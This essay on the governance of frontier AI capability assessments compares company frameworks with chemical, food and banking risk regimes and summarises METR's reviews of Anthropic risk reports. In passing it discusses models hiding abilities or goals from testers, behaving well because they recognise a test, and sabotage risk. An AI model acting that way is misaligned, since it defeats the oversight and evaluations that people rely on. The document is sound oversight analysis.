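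Karnofsky objects more generally to rules that bind a company before it knows what it will face. Such rules make it harder to do the wrong thing later if they were made with good foresight, but can prevent the right thing if they weren't. Staff who consider a requirement unreasonable may also meet its letter and ignore its purpose. He thinks that policies like Anthropic's depend mostly on people in the company who take them seriously, and that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write a policy that would work without such people.

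Karnofsky also had practical reasons for moving slowly on outside review. A reviewer with access to confidential material gains a lot of public credibility, and a company that thinks the review unfair can't easily respond without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety, and some may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviews. Government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices. Karnofsky nonetheless wanted regular outside reviews as soon as possible, and conceded that the policy should ideally require them at a lower level of capability than it does. He attributed the high threshold partly to a shortage of time.

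Lowering the stakes probably does make assessments more honest, but some of the stakes remain. If Anthropic finds that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, it may have to submit a heavily redacted report for outside review. At OpenAI, even a precautionary finding can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

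Second, a finding with smaller consequences for the company also achieves less. GovAI notes that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risk serious. A Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and still justifies releasing the model would not provoke the same reaction. The remedy therefore suits a framework meant mainly to inform people. If a threshold is supposed to stop a release, the stakes have to stay high, and the pressure Karnofsky describes becomes a reason to have someone who does not feel it make the determination.

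Anthropic does not defend the present arrangement as permanent. In its current policy, it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It says the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies might do this under voluntary arrangements in the shorter term. Its case for keeping the jobs together is largely that the tests are immature and established reviewers are lacking. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create such reviewers by committing now to work with them.

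### What the 1983 committee recommended

American regulators had the same kind of argument about chemicals more than forty years ago. Decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde had caused bitter disputes, and critics suspected that politics was shaping the science. One industry group wanted to move the scientific work out of the regulatory agencies, and a bill in Congress had a similar aim. Congress asked for a study, and in 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*.

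The committee divided the work in two. Risk assessment uses the available facts to describe the harm a substance may do. It can involve four steps:

- finding out whether the substance causes a particular harm
- working out how the harm varies with the dose
- estimating how much of it people are exposed to
- describing the resulting risk and its uncertainties

Risk management means deciding what to do, which also involves weighing costs, politics and engineering. The committee wanted agencies to keep risk assessment and risk management conceptually distinct, because even the appearance that policy had influenced the science could damage an agency's credibility. But it advised against moving assessment into a separate institution.

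The committee's main reason was that the underlying problem was a shortage of knowledge, and reorganising an agency produces no new data. It had also compared agencies and programmes with different degrees of separation, and found no clear evidence that policy intruded less on the science where the separation was greater. Separation also had drawbacks. An assessor has to know which limits are under consideration to predict how much of a chemical people would encounter under each one. A regulator needs to hear directly from the assessors how weak the evidence is and which assumptions the result depends on. The committee also expected the move to be disruptive and a separate institution to be slower to deliver the assessments regulators needed.

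This is credible support for keeping assessors and decision-makers in the same agency, but the committee attached conditions. It wanted the agency to submit a full written assessment to an independent scientific panel before any major action, including a decision not to regulate. Agency employees could not sit on the panel, and no one could help review a substance if they or their employer had a substantial economic interest in it or had taken a public position on it. The panel's opinion would not bind the agency, but the agency would have to address important criticisms. In an emergency, the agency could act first and get the review promptly afterwards. The committee thought much of the benefit would come before the review began, because people write more careful assessments when they expect serious scrutiny.

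It also recommended common guidelines for drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence. For example, a guideline might specify which mathematical model to use when estimating the effect of a small dose from experiments with large ones. Such guidelines are a form of pre-specification. A new independent board, rather than the assessors, would draft them and revise them as the science improved, and assessors could depart from them if they gave a scientific justification.

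If AI companies followed the 1983 scheme, a company's experts could run the tests and draft the determination. An outside panel would review the draft before release, even if the experts had found that the model had not reached a threshold. A separate board would decide in advance questions such as whether a refusal counts as a success. None of the three companies' frameworks requires this. Anthropic's comes closest, but the review it requires applies only in narrow circumstances and normally comes after the executives' decision.

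The comparison with regulators is also too favorable to the companies, which have a financial interest in the result. An agency that assessed formaldehyde did not make or sell it. Its officials faced political pressure, but a permissive finding brought them no revenue. An AI company assesses a product that it also makes and sells, and the committee would have barred a manufacturer's employees from even advising on the assessment of its own product.

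### What the 2009 report added

In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a later National Research Council committee kept the conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, and the support for guidelines. Its main addition on this point was that assessors and decision-makers should agree, before an assessment begins, on the problem and the options the decision-maker is choosing between. The committee thought that this made assessments more useful and easier for decision-makers to accept, and found that the US Environmental Protection Agency did it inconsistently.

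The advice fits AI testing well. A company considering whether to offer a model's hacking functions only to a few vetted security firms needs different evidence from a company planning to offer them to everyone. If the testers learn which plan the company is considering only after they have finished, they may have answered the wrong question. Agreeing on the question before testing carries little risk of motivated interpretation because there are no results yet. Discussing the release options after a bad score is much riskier, and the benefits of early contact don't depend on that later discussion.

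### Europe's separate assessor

Europe gave the jobs of assessing food risks and deciding what to do about them to separate institutions, which the 1983 committee had advised against. During the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe, then had to acknowledge a probable link between the cattle disease and a fatal brain disease in people. The episode badly damaged trust in officials who were responsible both for judging the danger and for looking after the beef trade. The European Union afterwards created the European Food Safety Authority to assess the risks, while the European Commission and the member states decide how to respond.

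For products that need approval, such as pesticides and genetically modified crops, the company that wants to sell the product supplies most of the studies, so it still does most of the measuring. The Authority interprets the results, and politicians make the decision. Critics have attacked the Authority for relying on these studies and for its experts' ties to industry. Moving the assessors away from the Commission did not by itself make them independent of the companies.

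The other drawback has been friction between assessment and decision. The Authority has repeatedly found particular modified crops to be as safe as ordinary ones. National governments have then failed to reach the majority needed to approve or reject them, and have left the Commission to decide. Some of this delay reflects disagreement about farming and consumer choice, which no scientific body could settle. But outsiders can also see that Europe's politicians are disagreeing about something other than the assessment. In the United States, where one agency does both jobs, it is harder for outsiders to see where the science ended and the policy began, and the 1983 committee recognised this as a threat to the agencies' credibility. The two systems differ in too many other ways for their records to show which produces better decisions.

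### Which jobs need the test-builders

The argument from expertise is strongest for measurement, which requires knowing why a model failed a task. Outsiders who lack that knowledge will make mistakes. A company's staff usually know the most about getting the best performance out of its model, but outside experts at Irregular and SecureBio also built their own tests for Astra.

The argument applies to about half of interpretation. Whether a score is valid is a technical question, and the people who built the test should be heard on it. The other half is deciding how certain to be before declaring a model safe. Two engineers could agree on every detail of a result and still disagree about whether a 10% chance of being wrong is tolerable, and knowing the test well gives neither a better claim to decide. Even on the technical half, the builders can write down why four of the 20 tasks should not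 count and let someone else judge whether the reason is good.

The argument is weakest for capability thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds rest on its definition of severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the gravest risks would get enough attention. That may be sensible, but experience in building tests doesn't help anyone decide whether the bar should be thousands of deaths or hundreds. Setting a threshold can also involve choosing a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while for one of its thresholds Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes the same model look less dangerous, because some of the help it gives was already available.

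Setting thresholds requires some technical knowledge. A threshold for biological weapons should reflect what actually stops people from making them, but biologists and intelligence analysts know more about that than the engineers who run the tests. The engineers' knowledge matters more for indicative thresholds, because someone has to translate "significant help" into a score on a particular test.

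Early thresholds are often wrong, and Anthropic has had to revise its definition of automated research more than once. But waiting for better understanding can cause problems too. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists no safeguards for Critical models. The company promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified them, and expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. It had not published the update when it concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Its staff were therefore rewriting the rules when they were least able to do so without a particular model in mind.

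## The case for separating the jobs inside the company

A company can divide the three jobs among its own staff. Separate teams would still have access to the model, the test logs and the colleagues who know why a task failed, so the company would lose little expertise. The teams would report to different managers, so the managers who want to release a model could not promote, pay or dismiss the people who interpret its test results.

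Many companies, especially banks, already organise their risk work on this principle. They usually use the three-lines model, which Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has adapted for AI developers.

### The three-lines model

In Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), the first line includes research leads, product managers and the executives above them, such as the chief technology officer. They take the risk by building and releasing the models, and they are also responsible for finding, estimating and reducing the dangers.

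The second line consists of risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, usually under a chief risk officer. They draft policies and limits, supply expertise that the first line lacks, and question whether its methods work. Schuett would generally not give this role to a company's existing safety or ethics teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

Both of these lines are part of management, but the third line, internal audit, is not. Internal auditors are employees who report to the board of directors, usually through an audit committee made up mainly of non-executive directors. Those directors work part time and depend on the executives for information, and the executives may tell the directors what they want to hear. The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate.

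In the invented example, the first line wants to release a model that solved 13 of 20 hacking tasks. The second line asks whether anyone has read through the seven failures and whether a score just under the threshold is good enough. Months later, an internal auditor reviews the records of a dozen such assessments to check whether staff looked as hard for faults in welcome results as in unwelcome ones.

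The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He counts its failure to prevent past scandals as only weak evidence against it, since the companies involved may have applied it badly. The evidence on internal audit alone is somewhat better but still limited. One study surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at German multinationals and found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though these perceptions are a poor substitute for measuring the risk itself.

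### Where the three jobs would fall

The three lines were not designed for capability tests, and they do not match the three jobs one to one. Measurement could go in either of the first two lines. Schuett has the first line estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, while US bank regulators have listed risk measurement among the duties of control staff, who belong to the second. Interpretation fits the second line best, because someone outside the product team should decide whether the evidence is good enough. The second line can also propose thresholds, but the board should approve them, since approving one means deciding how much risk the company will accept. Internal auditors should do none of the three jobs, because they would later have to judge their own work.

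| Line | Who sits in it | Part in the three jobs | In the published frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product leads and their executives | May run tests and supply evidence | Filled, but mostly without names |
| Second | Chief risk officer, risk and compliance staff | Interprets results, proposes thresholds, may run tests | Partly filled at Anthropic and OpenAI; nobody named at Google |
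| Third | Internal audit | None; checks how the others did theirs | Empty |
| Board | Directors, mostly not executives | Approves thresholds | Filled at Anthropic only |

Where the second line exists, it overlaps with the first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has several of a risk officer's duties but also approves releases, so the same person challenges a decision and helps to make it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a true second line, but its members are leaders from across the company, appointed by the chief executive.

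None of the three safety frameworks assigns internal auditors to check how the company reached a determination. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. Google may find it easiest to add such a check, because its parent company, Alphabet, already had internal auditors when Schuett looked in 2022. He thought that internal audit teams at large technology companies often neglected the dangers AI poses to society, and suggested assigning some of their members to those dangers. Smaller developers would have to create a team or at least appoint someone.

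### What internal auditors could check

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes four ways in which a company's evaluations can mislead it, with something for auditors to do about each:

- The company may never have tested for a particular ability. Auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and find out what other developers test for.
- Results from a laboratory may say little about the real world. Auditors could use one set of results to predict another, which would show decision-makers how far to rely on them.
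- The people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who built it, and they may play down a worrying result, "consciously or not". Auditors could sit in on the discussion and challenge the interpretation.
- A model may hide an ability from its testers. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for this themselves.

The third of these tasks is aimed directly at motivated interpretation, but an auditor who argues over what a particular score means is taking part in the interpretation. That auditor is then badly placed to tell the board whether the company interprets its results fairly. A company could avoid this by leaving the argument to the second line, or by having different auditors challenge individual interpretations and report to the board on their fairness overall.

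Auditors could also attend meetings, interview people and read documents to find out whether staff follow only the letter of the safety framework. They could give worried employees someone to tell. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An internal auditor could take the matter to the board without dangerous technical details leaving the company.

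Auditors have limited time to work before a release. OpenAI reached its determination less than four weeks after its first warning about Astra. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) estimates that even a "rapid assurance" review, which gives only limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks. Schuett accepts that auditors who found a flaw in an assessment might delay a release by weeks or months. So auditors are better suited to examining a sample of past determinations than to approving each new one. Approval before release would remain a second-line job.

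An audit's usefulness also depends on what it examines. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls) and of governance, meaning who decides what and on what information. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss the real problem. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but attackers got in through known flaws it had left unpatched. An auditor who confirmed only that a safety committee had met and recorded a decision could miss a problem in the same way. Reading the transcripts of a few failed hacking tasks to check whether the model had simply run out of time would take longer but be more useful.

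Few people have the skills to do this auditing. The obvious recruits are the company's own evaluation engineers, who would then audit tests they had recently designed. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend a cooling-off period before these engineers audit their earlier work. They favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews, while only employees see the most sensitive material. This protects secrets but weakens the specialists' check, because they have to accept the employees' account of whatever they cannot see.

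### How banks check their own models

Banks have faced a similar problem. In banking, a "model" is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as how many borrowers will default. The closest counterpart at an AI company is the evaluation rather than the AI model, because both produce a number that people with money at stake use to make a decision.

For fifteen years the main American text on the subject was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. The regulators named three requirements:

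- **Incentives.** Challengers should be separate from the people who develop the model, and their pay should reward critical review.
- **Competence.** They need enough technical skill to follow the model and enough knowledge of the business to see how it will be used.
- **Influence.** They need explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers, so that something happens when they find a fault.

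Reviewers need influence as well as skill and impartiality, because otherwise the company can ignore their reviews. The regulators suggested judging influence by how often a bank had changed a model or its use because of a validation (the bank's check that a model works as intended).

They wanted validators who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. They also recognised that developers are sometimes the best people to do part of the work, but then an independent party had to review that work critically and do further checks. This answers much of the argument that only the test-builders understand the tests.

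The regulators also described motivated interpretation, though not by that name. They wrote that business managers who rely on a model will question its results, but are less likely to do so when a result favors them. Control staff therefore needed the power to restrict a model's use. If validation revealed serious faults, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict it until the faults were fixed. Internal auditors were to check that validators had the right incentives to report problems. Auditors who did validation work could not take part in assessing the bank's overall system.

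One of the guidance's smaller provisions, that banks track overrides and examine the reasons for them, would suit AI companies particularly well. An override is a case in which staff use their own judgement to ignore or change a model's output. An AI company could likewise record and examine each case in which its assessors set aside what an indicative threshold implied. Suppose they did so ten times in two years, and nine of the ten changes favoured release. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, nine or more would favour release only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024).

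This would not prove bias. Tests go out of date and leak onto the internet, and both make a model look more dangerous than it is, so honest corrections might usually favour release. But an auditor could use the record to choose which decisions to reopen.

Banks can check their estimates more easily than AI companies can. A bank that forecasts its trading losses can later compare the forecast with its real losses, which is called back-testing. An AI company that finds its model unable to break into hardened systems may wait years for a real attack to show that it was wrong, and the absence of an attack is only weak evidence that it was right. The people who challenge its finding have to rely more on argument, so their independence matters more.

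### The 2026 revision

In April 2026, American regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter to its supervisors, attributes the change to experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and still asks for expertise, standing and "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". It omits the earlier sentence about validators having no stake in the outcome, and adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function.

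The new text is also a weaker rule. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are new and changing quickly.

Advocates of separate reporting lines can therefore cite banking as a precedent, though a weaker one than before. The 2026 revision lets each bank work out how to achieve objectivity. It only partly reverses the 2011 guidance, in which regulators already described independence as a means to an end and told supervisors to judge it by actions and outcomes. The regulators also published no evidence that banks with separate validators had done no better than others. Their flexible approach is easier to defend when examiners can visit the bank and inspect the result, and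 an AI company that adopted it on its own would have no such examiners.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice brings the three lines closest to being an obligation for AI developers. The Code is voluntary, but many developers have signed it, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among them, as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 requires them to allocate four kinds of responsibility for "systemic" risks, the Code's term for the most serious dangers of the most capable models. They correspond closely to the three-lines model:

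- **Ownership** means managing the risks, as the first line does.
- **Support and monitoring** is the work of the second line.
- **Assurance** means checking whether the company's risk processes are adequate, as internal audit does.
- **Oversight** belongs to the board or a similar body.

Companies can show that they have met this commitment by, among other things, keeping the executive in charge of support and monitoring out of research and product development. As Gomez and colleagues explain, the findings on adequacy must go to the board or an equivalent body, and the company must document who is responsible for them. It may use its own auditors, outsiders or both. (The Code deals separately with outside evaluation of the models.)

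The published frameworks don't assign responsibility for assurance, so signatories will have to do so. In late 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks. But the Code divides responsibility for managing risk without separating the jobs of measuring, interpreting and setting thresholds. A single team could choose the tests, run them, interpret the results and propose the thresholds, and the company could still satisfy Commitment 8 if other people monitored that team and reported on it to the board.

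### Separating assessors from developers

The industry's own advice puts the main division elsewhere, between the teams that build models and the teams that assess them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers keep these teams separate. The Forum says this makes assessments more objective, and it should, because people who have spent a year on a model have an interest in seeing it released.

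This division leaves both measurement and interpretation with the assessment team, because the Forum defines an assessment as a set of evaluations followed by analysis of the results. A company could follow the advice completely and still have the same five people choose the time limit, score the tasks and decide what 13 out of 20 means. Those people did not build the model, but they spent months building the test, and they may be slow to admit that it is too easy or that they failed to draw out the model's full ability.

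For certain releases, some developers also appoint what the Forum calls methodology reviewers. These reviewers examine the assessors' methods, analysis and conclusions, challenge their assumptions, and point out where a different approach might have led to a different answer. This is the closest the Forum comes to separating interpretation from measurement, but it describes the practice as optional and does not name the developers that use it.

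The Forum also suggests that companies may separate assessors from the final decision-makers, so that technical experts can think about safety without direct pressure from the project. At Anthropic, such a separation covers the experts who draft a Risk Report but not the two officers who approve it.

### One employer, one chief executive

All these teams still work for the same company. The chief executive can influence careers in all of them, and many employees own shares that could lose value if a release were delayed. Critics of the three-lines model in banking have complained that second-line staff work too closely with profit-seekers and come to share their attitude to risk. They also say these staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Internal audit has a better formal position, but Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways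 to influence it. Having several lines may even make matters worse if each relies on the others to catch mistakes.

Defenders of internal separation can reply that the interpreters and auditors would report to the board, so bad news would reach the directors without passing through the chief executive. This helps only if the directors can act on the news. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld information from them. After protests from staff and the public, Altman returned and several of the directors left. Schuett uses the episode to show how much can depend on what a board knows, but cautions that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome. The episode also shows that a board's legal power to overrule a chief executive may be hard to use.

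Protected appointments would strengthen the reporting line. The board, rather than the chief executive, would appoint the head of interpretation and set that person's pay, and only the board could dismiss them. The term would be long enough to outlast several releases. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have no such protection. Pay would be harder to get right. The 2011 bank guidance recommended tying validators' rewards to the quality of their reviews, and an AI company could pay its interpreters in cash instead of shares. But shares can be a large part of what these companies offer, so withholding them might drive away the few people qualified for the job.

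Written dissent is the least burdensome of the three protections. Anyone who disagreed with a determination would write down why, and the note would go to the board unedited. Anthropic already sends its Board and Trust the internal comments on each Risk Report. Directors may be unable to judge a set of hacking tasks, but they can understand a written objection that 13 successes out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate of 82%, and they can ask for another opinion. The note can only affect a release if it arrives in time. Requiring the board to read any dissent before a release would usually delay it by a day or two.

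Together these measures would make it much harder for a manager who wants a release to get a convenient determination, but they depend on the board wanting an accurate one. Internal audit gives directors information they lack. It cannot correct for interests they share with the executives. A bank's directors and executives have some reason to want accuracy, because a bank that trusts a bad model loses its own money. If an AI company underestimates what its model can do in an attacker's hands, much of the damage falls on people outside the company. Its board could therefore receive flawless reports from well-protected staff and still prefer a threshold of 85% to one of 70%.

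## The case for outside evaluators and publicly set thresholds

No reporting line inside a company can correct for directors who would accept more risk than the public would. Two proposals therefore give some of the work to people outside the company. One would have outsiders measure what a model can do, or interpret the results, because the company has a stake in what they show. The other would have a public authority set the threshold, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no connection with the company that built it.

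### Tests, reviews and audits

People use "outside evaluation" for at least three kinds of work. In a test, outsiders do part of the measuring by working with the model itself and choosing and scoring their own tasks, as Irregular did with Astra. In a review, they check the interpretation by reading the company's evidence and judging whether its conclusion follows. In a procedural audit, they do neither and check only whether the company did what its framework promised, such as sending a report to the board.

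The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an account of its members' practices, describes two narrower checks. Outsiders can rerun a company's test to replicate its results, or examine whether the test measures what it is supposed to. For example, a biology test might measure general knowledge of microbes rather than the ability to make a weapon. If a company reports that its model solved 13 of 20 hacking tasks, replication could reveal a scoring mistake, but only someone who examines the tasks would notice that they are too easy. The Forum suggests replicating results that fall close to a threshold. Replication requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which companies can't always share.

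### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

The best-documented outside reviews are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that two Claude models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. In spring 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in two parts.

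For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages removed from the public version, along with a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released parts of one.

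METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two main objections to the argument. First, Opus 4.6 may have behaved well partly because it recognised it was being tested, and Anthropic had not analysed this in depth. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do, and relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff. METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

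Anthropic revised the report within three weeks, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had not said clearly, in terms anyone could test, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The revisions improved the argument but did not change the conclusion.

The second review, on automated research, was harsher. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had become too easy for the model, so the company based its determination mainly on the survey, which had 16 respondents. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who put the chance at 2% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

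Five of the 16 participants at first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an accurate summary would have said so and reported that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

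Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers pointed to danger, which is as one-sided as looking for leaked solutions only when a model scores too high. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It also criticised the survey for asking about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR added that the reasoning overlooked a possibility, that models could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

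METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. Review therefore works better when the reviewer also tests the model, since the report alone could not have supported a confident answer. The evidence from public use is less reassuring, because a reviewer working before release, when a finding could do the most good, would not have it.

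Anthropic reviewed METR's drafts and could veto publication of either review, which limits what anyone can infer from METR's agreement. It vetoed neither, and its comments led METR only to reword one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR could also say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants companies' control over publication limited to removing sensitive information, and Anthropic's current policy promises future reviewers roughly that. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of several companies, no company had a right of approval, though METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

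METR's review was also limited in scope, as it did not cover the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The fault existed while METR was examining other parts of Anthropic's case. A reviewer of the biology sections might have missed it, but METR's agreement about automated research is no evidence that the safeguards against biological misuse were working.

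### Who would choose and pay the evaluators

METR did this work because Anthropic invited it to. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still said developers could use outside assessment "where appropriate" to complement internal work. In 2026 several proposals would have made outside assessment compulsory. They differ mainly in who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what they can see.

Anthropic (2026) itself made one of these proposals in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Large developers would have to engage at least one independent evaluator, which would receive the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would publish a review and could not have a financial interest in the developer. Anthropic recognised that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that government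 agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that public money or a common industry fund pay for the work.

Assigning evaluators at random could make a large difference. Suppose a model is borderline, and the three available evaluators would clear it with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 80%. A developer that can choose will pick the most lenient evaluator and get clearance 80% of the time. If an agency picks the evaluator at random, the developer's chance is the average, about 53%.

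Three Republicans and three Democrats are sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress. It went to committee in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The developer could pay the auditor but could not make payment depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

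The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months. It would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose narrow security rules, but the verifier would have to describe any significant limits on its access. Its reports would go to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate the wording first.

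To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods and how it would keep them up to date. Someone other than the developer would therefore specify the benchmarks and methods in advance. The government would have to revoke the licence if the verifier departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. It would also have to do so if models the verifier had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. The risk of losing its licence would give a verifier a reason not to be too lenient, even though being too strict could lose it clients.

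In October 2026 Politico published a different bill, which Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the pay did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have 72 hours to report it.

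Anthropic said the draft represented its June proposals, but the draft is weaker on independence. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and never allows the Commerce Department to set any. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. A ban on paying for results does little to prevent this, because a lenient evaluator can still hope for next year's contract.

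### Too few evaluators, too close to the companies

Few organisations can do this work. The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic acknowledge the shortage, and lawmakers have made allowances for it. Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models unless they have searched and found nobody suitable, or the model is as safe as one they have already assessed. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government first licensed one with capacity to take them on, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified.

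Supporters of the bill reply that demand for outside evaluators will create the supply. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects licences to attract former engineers from AI companies, people from the insurance industry and experts from government AI institutes. This is plausible, but the former engineers may still hold shares in the companies they left, and a rule excluding those who do would remove many of the best candidates. Anthropic suggests that evaluators disclose such interests and observe cooling-off periods.

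Reviewing an argument also takes fewer people than building a set of tests. METR began the sabotage review with a small team on 11 February and published it on 12 March (METR, 2026). That is about as long as OpenAI took to assess Astra, so a developer that shared its evidence early could have a review before release. The review of automated research took nine weeks, from 6 March to its publication on 8 May (METR, 2026), and waiting for it would have meant a real delay.

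Dependence on the company is a more serious weakness than the shortage. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR's reviews show that an invited reviewer can be blunt. It told Anthropic that the company's evidence did not support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion itself each time. Nobody has yet seen how a developer would treat a reviewer who announced that a model had crossed a threshold the developer said it had not. A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure, and payment from a common fund would reduce the rest. A field trial in which a central pool paid environmental auditors suggests that such a fund can work.

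Companies also have a good reason for secrecy. Detailed results on biological weapons could help someone build one, and sharing them with an evaluator gives thieves another place to steal them from. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect what they receive, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers make auditors work on site and restrict their notes. METR saw all five removed passages and still published detailed objections, which suggests that confidentiality need not prevent criticism. Outsiders have to trust METR's account of what it saw, but this is better than trusting the company alone.

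### Why the threshold is a public question

Even an evaluator with full access and no stake in the answer could report only how dangerous a model is, so someone else has to decide how much danger is too much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung contrast the usual capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly state how much risk is unacceptable. For example, a risk threshold might limit how much a model may increase the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Aviation and nuclear power regulators already use risk thresholds.

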